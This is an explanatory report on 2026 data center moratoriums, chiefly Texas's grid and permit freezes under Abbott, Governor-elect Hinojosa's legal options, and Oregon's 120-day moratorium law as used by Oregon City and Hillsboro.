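Developers also withdraw. In October, Amazon dropped its plans for data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, Loudoun County, after opposition from residents and elected officials (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). The county adopted its pause almost a month later. In New Mexico, local opposition, permitting trouble and a shortage of power have delayed Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development, and Davis and Olson report that Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost.

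No one publishes a reliable count of cancelled projects alone. The best recent figure is from Data Center Watch, which found that at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That was the highest quarterly number on record and roughly equal to the total for all of 2025, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). The figure combines blocked and delayed projects, and it ends before the surge of moratoriums in June.

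Data Center Watch's 75 projects in one quarter and the three in SemiAnalysis's audit measure different things. Data Center Watch counts disputed proposals at any stage, while SemiAnalysis checks whether a moratorium will delay projects it expects to be finished. In June, SemiAnalysis wrote that its forecast for data centers that the largest cloud companies build for themselves by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. Such a small change is consistent with residents mostly defeating proposals that were years from completion.

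Many of those proposals would have failed anyway for lack of power or money, so not all of them are lost capacity. But the audit doesn't show that local opposition has had almost no effect. Moratoriums came too late to stop most of what will open in 2027, while refusals and withdrawals affect later years, and nobody has yet measured how much.

### New pauses since the election

Local governments have continued to pursue limits on data centers since the November 3 election. On November 9, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Under the moratorium, the city won't accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center. Memphis, Tennessee, which also had a pause before the election, is working on permanent rules.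 A draft law there lists burdens the city associates with large data centers, including heavy demand for electricity and water, backup generators, battery storage and new substations.

Loudoun's vote on November 17 was the most significant of these decisions because of the size of the industry there. The election did not prompt all of them, because Edmond and Memphis already had pauses and Loudoun had begun work on its pause in July.

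### Moving to the next county

A developer facing a moratorium can wait, sue or look for land elsewhere. Moving is easiest before the company has bought the site or paid for a grid study. The next county may have similar land, the same utility and no moratorium, and its officials may want the tax revenue.

According to Direct Message News' *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (2026), one of the county's three supervisors voted against the freeze, arguing that it would push the largest developers toward small towns such as Palo, which has fewer than 1,100 residents and less staff to negotiate with a company like Google. If the supervisor is right, the moratorium would move the decision from a county with professional planners to a town with hardly any. Iceotope similarly argues that investment moves elsewhere when a moratorium blocks it.

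Both are plausible, but neither is strong evidence. The supervisor was making a prediction while facing a contested election, and Iceotope sells equipment to the industry. A good test would be to track where individual developers applied next after a moratorium. It also gets harder for developers to move when neighboring counties tighten their rules together. The campus that Prince William County refused was close to the Loudoun border, and Loudoun's supervisors voted to study their own pause the same month.

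When a moratorium pushes a data center elsewhere, whether residents benefit depends on what they object to. Moving the campus 20 miles away spares them the noise, but it may make no difference to their electricity bills, because a utility can spread the cost of new lines and power plants across all its customers, including those in towns that refused the data center. A state utility commission or legislature can change how those costs are divided, but a town council can't.

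Opponents therefore have good reason to take their case to state officials, even after winning a local moratorium. For much of the summer they made little progress with them. In early August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow New York's statewide moratorium. Texas froze state permits in September.

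## What did the Texas freeze of August to November 2026 stop?

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused approvals of new data center connections to the state's main grid on August 3 and froze environmental permits on September 21. The permit freeze lasted about eight weeks, and some construction approvals were still granted during that time. The grid pause held back far more capacity and appears to still be in force.

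### How Abbott changed course

In November 2025, at an event with Google executives, Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development". Ten years earlier he had signed a law exempting large data centers from sales tax for 20 years (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). His position changed in the summer of 2026, as rural communities turned against the industry. On June 10 he ordered that data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*). At a campaign stop on June 30, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to the tax break.

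The August order required the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) and ERCOT, the grid operator, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection and to let none advance until the audit was complete. Abbott's stated reason was that some data centers had failed to answer a PUC survey on their water and power use (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). He also had an electoral reason, since a Fox News poll released the week before put him one percentage point ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). Hinojosa, who wanted a moratorium until the legislature met, replied that Abbott's pause "could be for one day".

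### A queue five times the size of the grid's record

In early August ERCOT was tracking requests to connect more than 1,800 projects, most of them data centers, with a combined demand of 474 GW, up from 439 GW in May. Demand from ERCOT's existing customers peaked at a record 91.3 GW in mid-August, according to Shelley (2026), in *Data Centers*, testimony to a Texas House committee from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

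Most of those projects will never be built. Cobler reports that the Texas Tribune could identify only 248 planned data centers in the state, although hundreds more at earlier stages were in the queue. Developers have good reasons to request connections for more projects than they will build. Grid connections are scarce and slow to get, and a request costs little compared with a campus, so a company may apply before it has a tenant or financing. A company that wants one campus can also apply at several sites and build at whichever gets power first, in which case ERCOT's total counts the same data center several times. A 2025 state law on large loads is meant to discourage such requests, but the queue kept growing.

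ERCOT's own response was to study projects in groups, the first of which it called Batch Zero. Applications closed on July 10, and ERCOT was due to tell developers on August 7 whether they had qualified. Developers of successful projects would learn by spring 2027 how much power they could have. Webb writes that officials estimated that up to 200 GW of projects could qualify, but that only 65 GW was most likely to be built by 2032.

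The freeze's largest effect was that ERCOT postponed the whole study, after Abbott's letter arrived four days before the August 7 announcement. *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (KERA News, 2026) reported that about 300 large data centers could face delays. The research firm BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026). The warning came in the first week of the pause, when nobody knew how long it would last, so its figures are better read as estimates of what was at risk than of what Texas lost.

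The grid pause also had large gaps. Shelley pointed out that it did not cover data centers below 75 MW, those outside ERCOT's territory, or gas plants built next to a data center to supply it directly. He argued that it could encourage developers to build such plants, since onsite power would let them avoid the stalled queue. Public Citizen wanted a complete moratorium and had reason to stress the gaps, but they existed because the order applied only to projects that needed ERCOT's approval. The incentive was also real. By August, the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, had counted at least 39 gas plants proposed in Texas to power data centers.

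### What developers had to disclose

Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists five kinds of information that each project must provide:

- **Public money:** all state and local tax breaks, grants and other assistance that the project receives or expects.
- **Power:** projected annual and peak consumption, and any progress toward generating its own electricity.
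- **Water:** projected annual and peak consumption, the source of supply, and the type of cooling.
- **Neighbors:** measures to limit noise, light and traffic, including the distance from other properties.
- **Ownership:** who owns the project and who controls it.

ERCOT turned these into a survey and published the questions on September 18. It was separately checking whether large data centers were ready to be built, according to Weber (2026), in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*. This check is more likely than the survey to shrink the queue, because a speculative developer can answer questions about projected water use but would find it harder to show that a project is ready for construction.

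The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, had to carry out a parallel audit. With even rough answers, the state would know more about the industry's water use, but the answers would still be developers' projections, like the figure that Comanche Circle's developer later corrected.

At a PUC meeting on August 20, officials said they aimed to complete the audit by December. They also warned that the pause could affect ERCOT's long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). By November 5, ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects, or 93%. It told the PUC this was enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis".

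That is a much looser standard than the one Abbott set in August, when he said that any project that failed to comply must be denied a connection. A 93% response rate is excellent for describing how data centers as a group will affect Texas communities, but an audit of individual projects requires an answer from each one, and 32 had not yet answered. The survey also covered only 465 projects, about a quarter of the 1,800 in the August queue. ERCOT plans to publish its findings on December 10, and the PUC will discuss them on December 17.

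### The legal force of the letters

Abbott acted by letter. He did not issue a new law or regulation, and his letters had force mainly because the agencies followed them.

The August order shows the limits of this method, because the governor's letter did not change the timetable the PUC had already approved for Batch Zero. ERCOT therefore planned to ask the PUC for a "good cause exemption" from its own deadlines, according to *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper. Formally, the PUC would be excusing the delay.

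It is also unclear what law would have allowed ERCOT to refuse a project that ignored the survey. DLA Piper's summary of the order reads as if state law required the refusal, but Abbott wrote that projects must meet the requirements set by the PUC and ERCOT "and by state law". His press release names no statute that makes an unanswered survey grounds for refusal. Two weeks before the order, the PUC's chair, Thomas Gleeson, had asked the legislature for more authority over the industry, which suggests that he thought the commission's existing powers were not enough.

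The legal basis for freezing environmental permits looks even weaker. Abbott argued that TCEQ had to wait for the audit's results because it would need to consider them when ruling on applications. But the statutory standards TCEQ must apply give it little basis for considering most of those results. Information on water supply might be relevant to some of its decisions, but a data center's tax breaks have no obvious relevance to a ruling on a gas turbine.

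The governor had practical influence over the PUC and TCEQ because he chooses their chairs and nominates their commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. Both agencies said they were carrying out his instructions. But he could end the halt just as easily with another letter.

### The permit freeze and the 35 actions

The September 21 order closed some of the gaps in the grid pause, because TCEQ's authority extends to areas outside ERCOT and to onsite power. TCEQ issues air permits and the stormwater permits that developers need before they can clear, grade or excavate large building sites. Abbott wrote that "no other state agency shall move forward with regulatory approvals" until the audit information was in. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the freeze was to last until both ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board had completed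 their audits.

Four weeks later, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, a group that monitors the oil and gas industry, announced that TCEQ had taken 35 permitting actions for data center projects since the order. They identified the actions from the agency's own permitting documents. TCEQ had fast-tracked 14 applications or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven, and issued public notices for three (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

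Some of these actions, such as assigning an engineer or publishing a notice, move an application forward but don't allow the developer to build. The 11 stormwater approvals are the strongest evidence that the freeze was incomplete, because they allowed work on the ground to begin. The total counts actions, so a project that needed several permits may appear more than once. The list shows that TCEQ did not stop work during the freeze, but it can't show how much the agency slowed down without the number of actions it takes in an ordinary month.

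Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, answered that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them. "No permits have been approved," he said. TCEQ's interim executive director, Steven Schar, wrote to Abbott on October 19 that staff were screening applications and pausing those that fell under the order. Schar described the pause as covering construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers", according to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026).

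The distinction between approving and processing answers the complaint about the 14 applications and the three notices, but it doesn't explain the stormwater permits. On October 20, the day after Schar's letter, a TCEQ spokesman said the agency had suspended those permits, so they must already have been approved. Mesa reports that they cleared through an automated filing system. Most likely no employee approved them, and officials could have believed they were obeying the order while the software kept granting approvals.

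TCEQ then disabled the system and required developers to apply on paper so that staff could review each request (Foxhall, 2026, *TCEQ shuts down permit filing system amid data center dispute*). It suspended 17 construction approvals in all, six more than the groups had listed. KWBU's *TCEQ closes online permitting system* (2026) reports that the agency still denied violating the pause.

As of late October, the freeze did not appear to have changed emissions certifications or public notices for structures that support data centers, according to Larned (2026), in *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged*. One difficulty was deciding which projects the order covered. Vantage is building two data centers in San Antonio, and the gas plants on its sites belong to another company, VoltaGrid. Shelley complained in August that TCEQ treated the plants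 and the data centers as separate sources of pollution. If the agency separates them in this way, it could also conclude that a permit for a power company is not "sought by" a data center.

### What resumed in November

Abbott lost to Hinojosa on November 3. On Friday, November 13, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers would affect communities. By the following Monday, the agency was issuing permits again. A spokesperson said it had "resumed its normal permit review process", according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a Texas Tribune article reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror. Each waiting application still had to meet the usual standards.

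One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant of about 750 MW. Mesa, citing Politico, writes that the plant will serve a $24 billion data center that SpaceX has proposed at Starbase, its site in the Rio Grande Valley. A plant of that size would supply a campus without grid power, so the permit freeze had mattered more than the grid pause for projects like this one.

The reason Abbott's office gave does not match the condition he set. In September he wrote that TCEQ would issue no permits until the ERCOT and water board audits were complete. By mid-November ERCOT had collected its answers but had not published an analysis. The notice, as the Tribune describes it, did not mention the water board's audit. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen objected that TCEQ was issuing permits without explaining how it would use ERCOT's findings. Her objection is strong because using those findings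 was the whole justification for the freeze.

Hinojosa had predicted during the campaign that Abbott would lift the pause on November 4, the day after the election. He lifted it on November 13. The timing fits her view that the freeze was an election measure, but it also fits the survey's progress, since ERCOT had reported a 93% response rate on November 5, and the two explanations could both be true. If Abbott had wanted the audit to influence permits, he could have waited four more weeks for the report.

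The November notice covered only environmental permits. Abbott's August order on grid connections came in a separate letter, and neither the Tribune nor Mesa reports that he has withdrawn it. If ERCOT restarts Batch Zero right after the PUC's December 17 meeting, the study will be more than four months late, and developers who expected to learn their share of power by spring 2027 will probably have to wait longer. Abbott could also lift the grid pause himself before he leaves office on January 19.

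## What can Gina Hinojosa do about data centers as governor of Texas?

Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on data centers and takes office as governor of Texas on January 19, 2027. On that day she can ask state agencies to stop issuing permits, much as Greg Abbott did in September, and they may well comply. If they refuse, or if a developer sues, she will be in a much weaker position. The permanent rules she wants will need votes from a Republican state Senate.

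### The pledge

Candidates in Texas weren't talking about data centers when Hinojosa began her campaign in 2025, according to *There are no rules. It is the wild west of data centers* (Levy, 2026). On July 23, 2026, she called on Abbott to sign an "emergency executive order" imposing a moratorium until the legislature met. *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (Gina Hinojosa's campaign, 2026) also lists six protections she wanted the legislature to pass. Four of them roughly match proposals Abbott made in June, as The Texas Tribune and Mesa describe them.

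| What Hinojosa wants | Abbott's nearest proposal |
|---|---|
| Residents help decide whether and how data centers come to their communities | A ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods, and minimum distances from homes |
| Companies prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water | Data centers pay for their own infrastructure and add generation to the grid |
| Water contracts become unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply | Data centers reuse their own water |
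| No more subsidies | An end to the state tax break |
| Skilled, licensed union labor on construction sites | None reported |
| No nondisclosure agreements | None reported |

Hinojosa changed the promised length of the moratorium during the campaign. Under her July wording, it would have lasted until the legislature met, which it will do on January 12, a week before she takes office. On October 22, she promised in a video to halt all data center approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect Texans, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). That pause could last much longer, because the legislature may not pass any such laws. She also told a television station before the election that the moratorium would cover "any new permits", which suggests that projects that already have permits could continue.

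Two days after winning, Hinojosa said Texas needed "to stop what we are doing with data centers" until it had protections (Quasim, 2026, *Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa vows to halt data center expansion*). She was more conciliatory in later interviews but didn't withdraw the pledge. She told CNN that she didn't hate data centers, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas", and told a Houston station that the state had always been pro-business.

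These statements leave unclear whether the moratorium would cover grid connections, changes to existing permits, or a gas plant that a separate company owns on a data center's site. TCEQ had trouble with such plants during Abbott's freeze.

### An executive order

Abbott never issued a formal moratorium, according to *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026). Hinojosa has promised to go further, but in Texas an ordinary executive order is not much stronger than the letters Abbott sent to agencies. The state constitution divides executive power among several separately elected officials, and no general law lets the governor order an independent commission to refuse a permit. If the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality ignored such an order, Hinojosa would have no obvious way to enforce it.

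The Texas Disaster Act is an exception. Once a governor declares a disaster, executive orders under the act have the force of law, and the governor can suspend agency rules and some procedural statutes that would hinder the response. A declaration lasts 30 days, but the governor can keep renewing it. The legislature can end it by law, though in 2027 the Democratic House would have to agree. Hinojosa may have been referring to this act in July when she said, according to Courier Texas, that only the governor could issue "an emergency executive order".

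A disaster order could bind an unwilling agency, but Hinojosa would first have to show that a disaster exists. The act defines a disaster as the occurrence or imminent threat of widespread or severe damage, injury, or loss of life or property. Its examples include drought, water contamination and an energy emergency. Data centers could make a drought or a power shortage worse. But many of the projects a moratorium would stop are years from operating, so a developer with a pending application could sue and argue that the threat isn't imminent.

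Texas courts have interpreted these powers broadly. In *Abbott v. Harris County* (2023), the Texas Supreme Court sided with Abbott over his ban on local mask mandates, issued under the same act during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a construction boom fits the definition of a disaster far less well than a pandemic does, so Hinojosa would be taking a considerable legal risk.

### Letters to Abbott's appointees

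Hinojosa can more easily write to the agencies, as Abbott did. Mesa notes that she can rescind or replace his directives on her first day. If his August pause on grid connections is still in force then, she can leave it in place.

Abbott's letters worked mostly on agencies that he had staffed. He has been governor since 2015, and commissioners at TCEQ and the PUC serve six-year terms, so he had appointed every sitting commissioner. Hinojosa will be writing to the same commissioners in January. Abbott's freeze is good evidence that they will follow the governor who appointed them, but weak evidence about how they will treat a successor from the other party. When Abbott ordered his audit in August, Hinojosa's campaign accused him of putting "his own appointees in charge of the cover story" (*Hinojosa on Abbott’s Data Center Political Theater*, 2026).

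The commissioners may still go along with her. One whose term is about to end may want to be reappointed, and an agency that wants new powers or more money benefits from the governor's support. The Texas constitution also lets the governor require state officers to provide written information about their work. Hinojosa could demand a list of every data center application at TCEQ, which might prevent another dispute like the one in October over what the agency had approved. But if the commissioners answered her questions and kept issuing permits, neither she nor a data center's neighbor could sue them just for ignoring a letter from her.

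TCEQ could also be sued for obeying her. Under the Texas Clean Air Act, the agency "shall grant" a permit within a reasonable time if the plant will use the best available pollution controls and nothing indicates that its emissions would defeat the purposes of the act, which include protecting public health. If TCEQ doesn't act promptly, the state Water Code lets people affected by the delay ask a court to make it act. Developers had little reason to sue over Abbott's eight-week permit freeze. But a freeze from January 19 to September 1, when new laws usually take effect, would last more than seven months, and TCEQ would find it much harder to argue that this was a reasonable time. The attorney general's office would normally defend TCEQ, and the incoming attorney general is also a Democrat.

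Governors can also discourage projects without a formal decision. According to San Antonio Current, Abbott said in July that one developer had dropped its plans for a site near Cedar Creek Lake, which is southeast of Dallas, because the proposed data center fell short of his standards. This explanation comes from Abbott, and the developer may have had other reasons. But a company that expects four years of opposition from the governor may drop a marginal project before any agency rules on it.

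### Appointments

*Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) points out that the new leaders of Texas can appoint new environmental regulators. This would slowly give Hinojosa more dependable agencies. TCEQ has three commissioners, and one commissioner's term ends in the late summer of each odd-numbered year. The PUC has five, with one or two terms ending on a similar schedule. Unless someone leaves early, Hinojosa will fill her first TCEQ seat around September 2027 and won't have appointed a majority there until 2029.

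Hinojosa can't realistically replace the current commissioners early by firing them. The constitution lets a governor remove only officials whom that governor appointed, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A commissioner she tried to dismiss could sue to keep the job. The education commissioner's term, by contrast, runs alongside the governor's, and Quasim reports that Hinojosa was already interviewing replacements two days after the election.

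She can change the chairs of TCEQ and the PUC on her first day, but if there are no vacancies she must choose from Abbott's appointees. A new chair would control the agenda and have some influence over staff, but would have only one vote. TCEQ's commissioners choose its executive director, who issues many routine permits.

New commissioners also need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, so Republicans can reject anyone she nominates. She can delay that vote by appointing someone when the Senate isn't in session, because the appointee can start work at once and faces a vote when senators next meet. The 2027 regular session ends on May 31, so someone appointed that September could serve until the 2029 session without a vote. A special session before then would give senators an earlier chance to reject that person.

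### The veto, the budget and special sessions

Hinojosa can veto bills, and the legislature needs two-thirds of each chamber to override her. She could veto a bill to end a moratorium, but she can't use the veto to make an agency stop issuing permits.

She can also strike individual items from the state budget. Abbott did this in 2021 to the legislature's own funding, after Democrats walked out to block a voting bill. House Democrats and legislative staff asked the Texas Supreme Court to overturn the veto, and the court declined. Striking the money for TCEQ's permitting work would therefore bind the agency, unlike a letter. But Hinojosa would gain very little from it, because it would also delay permits for refineries, landfills and everything else TCEQ regulates, and the budget lawmakers write in 2027 doesn't begin until September of that year.

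Only the governor can call a special session, which lasts up to 30 days and can pass laws only on subjects the governor chooses. During the campaign, Hinojosa wanted one to repeal data center tax breaks. The regular session will have begun when she takes office, so a special session would be useful only if lawmakers had not acted by the time the regular session ends on May 31. She could then call as many special sessions as she wanted, but she can't make lawmakers pass anything. Abbott called four in 2023 and still failed to get private school vouchers through the House that year.

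### The 2027 session

The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, with a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. Senfronia Thompson, a veteran Democrat, said within days of the election that she had enough votes to become House speaker (Leh, 2026, *Longtime lawmaker Senfronia Thompson announces run for Texas House Speaker*). House Republicans have nominated Shelby Slawson, but Thompson is still expected to win (Downey, 2026, *Katrina Pierson named chair of Texas House GOP Caucus*).

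Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic lieutenant governor-elect, will preside over the Senate, but Republican senators can greatly weaken the role, according to KETR's *GOP state senators could emerge as last protectors of party power* (2026). Senators write the rules that give a lieutenant governor much of the position's influence, including the power to choose committee chairs. Goodwin takes office a week after the session opens, so senators could change the rules before she presides. If they do, a Republican committee chair could decline to hold a vote on a House bill on data centers.

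Of the proposals, a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers has the clearest path to passage. Mesa reports that 23 senators back it, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee. Democrats will hold at most 15 of the Senate's 31 seats, so if all 23 are in the new Senate, at least eight must be Republicans.

That level of support could also let the repeal take effect sooner. Two-thirds of all members in each chamber (21 senators and 100 of the 150 House members) can make a law effective immediately instead of on September 1. The 23 backers would be enough in the Senate if they also agreed to the earlier date.

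Hinojosa can help the legislature vote on data center bills sooner. The Texas constitution restricts what the legislature can pass in the first 60 days of a session, but the governor can lift the restriction for a subject by declaring it an emergency, even if there is no disaster. If she did so for data centers, lawmakers could vote on those bills before mid-March.

The other protections will probably divide the Senate. In July, ERCOT joined the PUC in asking the legislature for more authority over large electricity users (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies respond to governor's data center directive*). Republicans could grant it and present it as Abbott's policy. A requirement for union labor is much less likely to pass a Republican chamber.

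Republican senators have reasons to pass some regulation of data centers. Most of the data centers planned in Texas are in conservative, rural districts, The Texas Tribune reported, and they have angered many Republican voters there. In an August University of Texas poll that Bickerton cites, 57% of registered voters opposed building a data center in their community and 30% supported it.

Hinojosa has promised to keep the moratorium until new laws pass, so the Senate can affect how long it lasts. If the moratorium holds, each month costs developers money and gives them a reason to press Republican senators for a deal. If a court suspends it or TCEQ ignores it, the industry loses little if senators don't act. The agencies' response in January could therefore affect the bills as well as the permits.

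Hinojosa will also have to decide which laws are enough to end the moratorium. She might, for example, accept a package on taxes, utility bills and water without the labor requirement. If she lifted the moratorium when she signed the package in June, developers could have more than two months to get permits before the new rules took effect. Keeping the moratorium until September would prevent that but make a lawsuit more likely.

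### How others have responded

The Dispute Index reports that the Data Center Coalition says its members will keep building in Texas. This is believable for campuses that already have permits, and developers of earlier projects have an interest in sounding confident. Kearney and Crooks describe an industry "plunged into uncertainty". Even before the election, developers didn't know whether they would get back hundreds of millions of dollars in grid connection deposits.

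Data center companies were more comfortable with Abbott's approach, and several praised it in August. Hinojosa replied in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026) that "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws". She objected that companies could ignore the guidelines after the election. The same objection applies to her own letters, and explains why she wants statutes. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen think Abbott's decision to resume permits in November made a quick deal with developers less likely, because Democrats will press her harder to take a firm stand.

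Construction unions could gain from Hinojosa's proposed labor rules but lose work during a moratorium. She says some unions object to current rules that let builders use unlicensed electricians when workers are scarce. "People will die," she told the San Antonio Current. Requiring licensed union labor might win those unions' support for her bill, but electricians who expect to work on a new campus in 2027 have reason to want a short moratorium.

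Rural counties want a say over data centers. When Hill County passed its short-lived moratorium in May, Commissioner Jim Holcomb said that developers had found "a sweet spot" in a state with few regulations and were arriving faster than the county could cope, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Hinojosa's promise of "a seat at the table" appeals to such counties but could mean several things, such as a public hearing, where residents could object, or zoning power, which would let the county refuse a project. She can't give counties zoning power without the legislature.

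Some of the best-known Republican critics have talked about Elon Musk instead of permits. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis predicted that Texas Democrats would "go after" Musk, whose companies SpaceX and Tesla are based in Texas, and Senator Ted Cruz made a similar prediction about Democrats in Congress. Musk, who had supported Abbott, joked that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". Hinojosa has since told Fox News that she looks forward to working with Musk as long as it benefits Texans. President Trump said he would work with states that want data centers, but that doesn't limit what a Texas governor can do.

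### Clayton Tucker and water

Clayton Tucker, who will become agriculture commissioner in January, promised ranchers a fight over water, but he will have little power to keep data centers from using it. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, not the agriculture commissioner, issues rights to take water from rivers and lakes, and local groundwater districts regulate wells in much of the state. Elsewhere, landowners can generally pump the water beneath their land with few limits.

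The Texas Department of Agriculture has a nonvoting seat on the regional groups that plan the state's water supply, and it distributes federal grants that small rural towns often spend on water and sewer lines. Tucker could use the planning groups to challenge developers' estimates of water use, which are hard to check. A figure that a Granbury resident gave at Hinojosa's July event is equally hard to check. She said local data centers were taking 2.5 million gallons a day from the Brazos River and Lake Granbury, nearly 17 times what the developer of Comanche Circle first requested in the same county.

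Tucker is elected statewide, so he doesn't answer to Hinojosa and could publicly oppose a deal he thought was too weak on water. His main influence will probably be with ranchers whose senators are Republicans. Hinojosa's proposal to make some water contracts unenforceable would protect those ranchers' towns more than anything his department can do, and it needs Republican votes in the Senate to become law.

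## How do Oregon's city and state halts fit together?

Oregon City, just south of Portland, adopted a 120-day moratorium on new data centers on November 4, 2026, the day after the election. Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, had already told state regulators to stop approving air and water permits for data centers. A developer who needs approvals from both the city and the state has to wait until both halts end.

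The election results can't have prompted Oregon City's moratorium. State law requires a city to give 45 days' notice before its final hearing on a moratorium. Notice for a November 4 hearing was therefore due by September 20, almost three weeks before Kotek's order on permits.

In August, Clackamas County, which includes Oregon City, had one known data center and no applications for more, according to Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Clackamas County to consider data center moratorium* (2026). The county was considering its own moratorium anyway. Commissioner Paul Savas said he would rather do something than "sit back and get an application that we're not prepared for".

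Savas had a good legal reason to hurry, because local officials in Oregon generally have to judge a land-use application by the rules in force when the developer filed it. Most local codes in the state have no specific rules for data centers, and if a town writes some only after receiving an application, it probably can't apply them to that project.

### Why the limit is 120 days

Oregon law lets cities and counties pass moratoriums only on narrow grounds and for short periods. The main provision, section 197.520 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, requires them to notify the state's land-use department, hold a public hearing and make written findings.

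A city can justify a moratorium by showing that new development would exceed the capacity of public facilities such as its water or sewer system. It must estimate the shortage and limit the moratorium to the areas where the shortage would occur. *Oregon Code § 197.530* then gives the city 60 days to adopt a program to correct the shortage. The moratorium can last six months after the city adopts the program, and the city can extend it.

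A city that can't show such a shortage has to demonstrate a "compelling need", and its moratorium can then last no more than 120 days before an extension. For land in or next to a city, the council must find that:

- existing rules can't prevent "irrevocable public harm" from development
- the moratorium won't unreasonably restrict the supply of housing or of commercial and industrial space
- other ways of achieving the same aim are unsatisfactory
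- the harm of having no moratorium outweighs the effects on other local governments, including any development that moves to them
- the city has the resources to finish its new rules in time.

Oregon City chose 120 days, which suggests that it relied on compelling need. A shortage of water or sewer capacity is hard to estimate when nobody has proposed a particular data center. The 120-day limit doesn't apply to moratoriums on rural land, where a county must instead adopt a work plan and a schedule.

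The finding about irrevocable harm looks the easiest to challenge, since a developer could argue that a town with no applications faces no harm. The town could answer that a single application under the old rules might commit it to a large campus for decades. The Land Use Board of Appeals, a state tribunal, decides such disputes. Under *ORS 197.540*, state agencies, other local governments and anyone whose interests are substantially affected can ask the board to review a moratorium.

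According to a State of Oregon digest of rulings, the board held in a 1997 case that it could not strike down a moratorium's original adoption unless someone had appealed within 21 days. If Oregon City's decision became final on the day of the vote, that deadline passed on November 25. An extension would give opponents another chance to appeal, because the board can also invalidate an improper extension.

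To extend a compelling-need moratorium, a city must hold another hearing, with 14 days' notice to the state. The city must find that the problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress toward solving it. Each extension can last up to six months, and the statute sets no explicit limit on the number of extensions. To broaden a moratorium, a city must repeat the adoption procedure, because the Oregon Court of Appeals held in a 2008 case about Portland that amending a moratorium requires the same procedure as adopting one.

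These are the resulting dates for three cities, assuming that each moratorium took effect when the council adopted it:

| City | Adopted | End of 120 days | Latest end with one full extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsboro | July 27, 2026 | November 24, 2026 | Late May 2027 |
| Woodburn | September 14, 2026 | January 12, 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| Oregon City | November 4, 2026 | March 4, 2027 | Early September 2027 |

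Oregon City therefore has until March 4 to put permanent rules in place or extend the moratorium. If it waits until the last possible day to hold a hearing on an extension, it must notify the state by February 18. By then it will also need some evidence of progress, such as a draft ordinance.

### What Hillsboro did with its 120 days

Hillsboro, west of Portland, has far more at stake. In July it had 23 data center sites covering 570 acres, 16 built and seven in permitting or construction, according to city figures in Megaw (2026), *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. Residents learned in the spring that technology companies had secured decades' worth of property tax breaks there, as OPB's *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026) reports.

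The city's moratorium covers new and expanded data centers and battery storage facilities, but only where they are the "primary use" of a site. City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) classifies a data center as a primary use if it takes up more than 20% of the floor area, more than 20% of the original construction value, or more than either 20% or 20 MW of the site's electrical capacity. A factory with a modest server room would therefore be exempt. Any project whose developer had already applied would also be exempt, which probably includes most or all of the seven unfinished sites.

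Hillsboro scheduled a planning hearing on permanent rules for August 26 and a final reading of the code changes for October 6, only 71 days after the moratorium began. In October the council unanimously approved zoning rules on where data centers can go and how developers must seek approval, according to Focal News' *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Building standards and environmental requirements were to follow, and the studies for them were still under way in mid-November.

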